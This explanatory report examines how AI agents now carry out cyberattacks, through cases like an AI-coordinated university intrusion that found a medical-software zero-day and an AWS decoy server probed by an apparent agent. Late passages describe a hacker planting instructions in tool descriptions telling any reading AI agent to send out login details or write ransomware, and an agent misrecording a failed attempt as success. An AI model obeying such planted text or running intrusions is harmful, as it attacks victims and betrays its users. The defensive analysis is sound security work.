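The claims about AI come from other people. According to Fortune (2025), the security company CrowdStrike found that North Korean applicants used AI to sound fluent in English and, once hired, to write messages and keep up several jobs at once. CrowdStrike thought they very likely also used deepfakes, AI-generated video that gave them another face in interviews. In MENA Tech's *Securing the GenAI era*, Moses said that candidates could now get AI-generated answers during interviews and that in-person interviews were the best deterrent.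 If CrowdStrike is right, AI helps the same workers apply for and hold more jobs, much as it helped the firewall hacker reach more victims.

### What other security chiefs worried about

AI phishing has not been every security chief's main concern. In July 2024 the investment firm Team8 surveyed more than 100 security leaders at a retreat, and three-quarters said that fighting it had become an uphill battle. But several of the attendees interviewed for *SoftBank, Mastercard, and Anthropic cyber chiefs sound alarms on AI phishing* (Goldman, 2024) raised other concerns. Adam Zoller of Providence, an American hospital group, said he worried most about protecting data when suppliers added AI to their products, sometimes in an update that nobody had told him about. Gary Hayslip of SoftBank shared that worry.

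Schmidt told The Record that "humans" kept him up at night more than any tool or technique. By May 2026, according to TechCrunch, he was most focused on the risk from companies' own AI tools.

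## Are AI systems now carrying out attacks themselves?

AI systems have carried out attacks themselves in at least a few documented cases. In 2025 Schmidt said that Amazon had not yet seen an AI system carry out a sophisticated attack from start to finish. In November 2026 Amazon published a case that comes close. A hacker gave AI agents a list of universities' internet addresses and a short goal. The agents chose their own steps, found a flaw that apparently nobody had reported, and used it to write files to a server. It is still unknown how often this happens.

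### Schmidt's caution in 2025

Schmidt told Runtime he had not seen an AI system complete a whole break-in "with any sophistication" after someone named a target in plain English. He warned against treating AI as "some kind of magical capability". In his undated interview with The Record, he said hackers were not yet using AI "in any large scale to do the actual attacking process", but were using it to become more skilled.

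One good example is enough to show that AI systems now carry out attacks from start to finish. The statement about scale is harder to check because it requires counting attacks with and without AI. Schmidt said "yet" both times, so later cases don't show that he was wrong when he spoke.

He was cautious because, he argued, AI doesn't change how code works. A program that steals a database has to open the database, read it and send the contents somewhere, whether a person or an AI wrote the program. Defenders who watch for those actions will still see them.

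That argument is good for code written by AI but weaker for an agent that decides what to do next. Each step may look familiar, but the agent can take the steps in an unexpected order and leave defenders much less time to respond. Schmidt also told Runtime that Amazon could usually tell an automated break-in attempt from one crafted by a person, because the behaviour and tools were different. An agent is automated, but it changes its approach when something fails, as a person would.

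### Why he thought defenders were ahead

Schmidt also told Runtime that defenders were benefiting far more from AI than attackers were, though he said this might last only "a brief period of time". He based this on two kinds of work at Amazon.

Amazon's security engineers review thousands of applications a month, and a feature can't launch until its review is finished. These reviews used to add months to some projects. Amazon trained language models on its past reviews, including the flaws engineers found and the changes that fixed them. The models now flag similar problems in new software for a person to check, so new engineers can draw on what their senior colleagues have learned.

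The other was incident response, in which engineers work out what an intruder did and how to stop it. Schmidt said AI had cut some of the work of matching up records from hours to minutes. CyberScoop's *How Amazon Web Services uses AI to be a security ‘force multiplier’* (2025) gives the example of an engineer asking, in ordinary language, for every attempt to break into one version of a database from addresses that a particular hacking group normally uses.

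Schmidt told CyberScoop that a skilled person had to approve any action such as blocking traffic, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Amazon was also testing how much it could automate. He told The Record about two agents, one that tries to break into systems and one that writes detection rules and fixes the flaws. He expected that an agent would soon repair employees' workstations by itself. He was much more careful about the systems that run Amazon's shop, where a mistake would do more damage.

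All this is decent evidence that AI saves Amazon's engineers time, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers, because Schmidt offered no comparable measurement for attackers. Amazon can also train on an archive of past reviews that few other organisations could match.

### Intrusions since late 2025

In November 2025, about five months after the Runtime interview, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. *Can AI Attack the Cloud?*, a post on a site for software developers, says this moved the discussion from whether such attacks could happen to the fact that they were happening. That percentage is hard to interpret, though. If people chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps, the remaining 10–20% may have included the most important decisions.

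The same post describes an experiment in which Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a team of AI agents called Zealot. The agents carried out a complete attack on a cloud system in under three minutes. The experiment shows what agents can do, but it didn't measure how often criminals use them.

On 28 November 2025, an intruder used login details left in publicly accessible storage to gain full control of an AWS account in eight minutes. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* reports that the security company Sysdig found strong evidence that AI helped explore the account, write code and make decisions. Sysdig called the attack AI-assisted, so a person may have directed it, as the hacker did in the firewall campaign of early 2026.

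The AI's role varied in later cases. In 2026 Google identified what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that hackers had developed with AI, meaning one that uses a flaw attackers know about before a fix exists. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, and Google thinks its discovery may have stopped them. AI apparently helped develop the exploit, but nobody has shown that it would have carried out the attack.

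In July the security company Sygnia described a lone attacker who used AI agents to complete an attack in 72 hours, according to *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026). Sygnia estimated that the attack would normally take weeks without AI.

Better evidence comes from records of the instructions that hackers give their AI systems. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed such records from hackers' computers for Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco. The hackers were using ordinary commercial products, including the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex. Such records show what the person asked for and what the AI did in response, which researchers can only guess at when their evidence comes from the victim's side.

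*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes an operator whose agents took part in real break-ins, including one that gave access to the system behind a university's campus cards. But in another part of the operation, the AI wrongly recorded an attempt as a success, and later agents treated this as fact. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the system kept assigning work that depended on the mistake.

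### The attacks on universities in September 2026

The case that best fits Schmidt's description began on 8 September 2026 and lasted about 48 hours. A hacker used Cairn, a free tool that coordinates several AI agents. Its developers built it for defenders, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026). The hacker gave Cairn addresses belonging to universities in East Asia and asked it to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine.

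CJ Moses, who had made the 750 million claim two years earlier, said the agents planned, acted and adjusted without the hacker choosing each step. Amazon could see this because the hacker had left the Cairn server open to anyone on the internet. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that Amazon's analysts found the server on 10 September and read the instructions and the agents' output.

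On one target the agents found a flaw in MONAI Label, free software for labelling medical images. They went from mapping the software's functions to writing files of their choice on the server in about 11 minutes, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). The breach was serious, but the whole attack took longer than 11 minutes. Amazon was highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, warning or mention of it in vulnerability databases. It was only moderately confident that the hacker was linked to China.

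Other attempts failed, including one operation that took 148 actions over 16 hours. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of login details without getting in. The agents were persistent and sometimes inventive, but they also wasted a lot of effort.

Amazon concluded that "Agentic offensive operations are already happening". The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, put the MONAI Label flaw on its list, and *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that federal agencies had to patch it. The listing supports Amazon's account of the flaw, but the claim that agents found it by themselves still depends on Amazon's reading of the server's records.

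### The decoy case of December 2026

AWS published the case of the 94 actions on 3 December 2026. AWS had disguised one of its decoys as a Model Context Protocol server, with fake tools that appeared to hand out login keys for cloud accounts and run commands.

The visitor asked for the list of tools. According to Sugue, it picked and used the tool that gave out keys within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It tested the fake keys within ten seconds. Then it tried to secure a way back in, looked through storage and user accounts, and asked for a key to Amazon's AI service. It tried five ways of copying out the fake data, changing its approach when one failed. All this took 12.7 minutes, or about eight seconds per action, and the visitor made no syntax errors.

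*Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart. The longest pauses lasted 30 to 68 seconds and came when the visitor changed tactics. A conventional script, which follows instructions written in advance, could have been just as fast. The argument for an AI agent is that the visitor used tools it had never encountered, which a script could not have done.

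We can be fairly sure that nobody was typing each command, since no one can read a list of tools and respond in a third of a second. But someone may have been supervising. A minute's pause at a change of tactics could have been a language model working out a longer plan, or a person reading the results and typing a new instruction.

A script can't be ruled out, because programs can read the protocol's tool lists, which also describe the input each tool needs. A programmer could write a script that looks for promising words in any such list and tries whatever matches, with a few alternatives in case one fails. An agent seems the more likely explanation because such a script would be unusually flexible, but Amazon was right to claim only moderate confidence.

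A decoy could test this more directly by giving its tools meaningless names, so that a visitor would have to understand the descriptions to choose the right one. It could also include a harmless written request, which a language model might follow and a script would ignore. Records from the attacker's side would be even better evidence, and Amazon had those in the university case.

Speed alone is a poor guide to whether an AI is carrying out an attack. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion into four AWS accounts over 16 days, during which 56 requests arrived in 141 milliseconds. At one every 2.5 milliseconds, they came too fast for a language model to have read each reply before sending the next request, so the AI had presumably started a script. The failed 16-hour operation against a university averaged one action every six and a half minutes, so a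 defender who looked only for rapid activity would have missed it.

We also can't infer much from the decoy case about how common such agents are. AWS chose software that AI agents use, so the decoy was more likely than most to attract one. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many similar decoys AWS ran, how many visitors used the fake tools, and how many of those behaved like this one. Agents may be more common than Amazon's one detailed account suggests, because an agent running standard commands on an ordinary decoy could easily be mistaken for a script.

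Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* describes a decoy better suited to this question because it is designed to detect AI agents among its visitors. The decoy has logged more than 16.6 million interactions. Amazon could run a similar test across MadPot and publish the monthly share of visitors that appear to be AI agents.

The December research included other signs of hackers experimenting with AI agents. One hacker ran a team of agents through someone else's exposed AI server, giving them a chat channel for sharing results and tasks that included guessing passwords and thinking up cryptocurrency frauds. Another tried to plant hidden instructions in a decoy's tool descriptions, telling any AI agent that read them to send out login details or write ransomware. If this worked, the victim's own agent would carry out the attack, but AWS thought the hacker was only testing the idea.

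### Do defenders still have the advantage?

Schmidt spoke about AI and attacks again at re:Invent in December 2026. As Knight reports, he said problems that once took days, weeks or months to develop now took seconds. He said state hackers were "not necessarily getting better at what they do", but could attack many more targets.

He still held that AI speeds up existing methods, but he put much more emphasis on the harm that speed can do. He now said that AI was putting many more people at risk, whereas in 2025 he had said only that some attacks might become more numerous.

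The university case suggests Schmidt may be too confident about skill. Finding an unknown flaw has usually taken expertise, but in this case someone careless enough to leave a server open got one from a free tool. The big state groups Schmidt was talking about could already find such flaws, so he may be right about them. But he had told Runtime that sensible hackers save their best techniques for the hardest targets. If agents make new flaws easy to find, hackers will have less reason to hold them back.

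Amazon benefits commercially if customers believe that attacks are getting faster and that AI can protect them, and if they feel safe enough to buy more AI. At the same conference, AWS promoted Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical proof to check what AI agents can do, and an expansion of Continuum, its autonomous security service, to cover live attacks. Kelly (2026), in *Trust and security top of mind*, describes security as a key focus of AWS's new strategy for selling AI agents to businesses. Amazon's commercial interest does not make its cases false, but it is a reason to give more weight to the ones that outsiders can check.

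Defenders have had some successes. Google may have stopped a mass attack before it began, and MadPot detected attempts to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell four days before the flaw was made public. Elastic's researchers built two new detection rules from the traces that the intrusion they studied left in AWS's ordinary activity records. That supports Schmidt's view that familiar methods of detection still work.

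Time is the larger problem. Cutting an investigation from hours to minutes is a great improvement, but the intruder in November 2025 had full control of an account after eight minutes. A company that waits for an engineer to read an alert and approve a response could easily take longer. Letting software respond by itself would be faster but could shut down something important by mistake. In December 2026 Amazon's engineers were doing less of the analysis and directing automated systems instead, but people still had to approve the most disruptive measures.

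Amazon may well still be ahead of the hackers who attack it, but we can't tell from its evidence whether the same is true of a university with a few administrators and free software that nobody has checked in years. To test this fairly, researchers would have to follow organisations of different sizes and record how many intrusions each one stopped before the intruder took anything. Schmidt has published no such figures, and his examples come from Amazon, which has far more security engineers than most of the targets in these cases.
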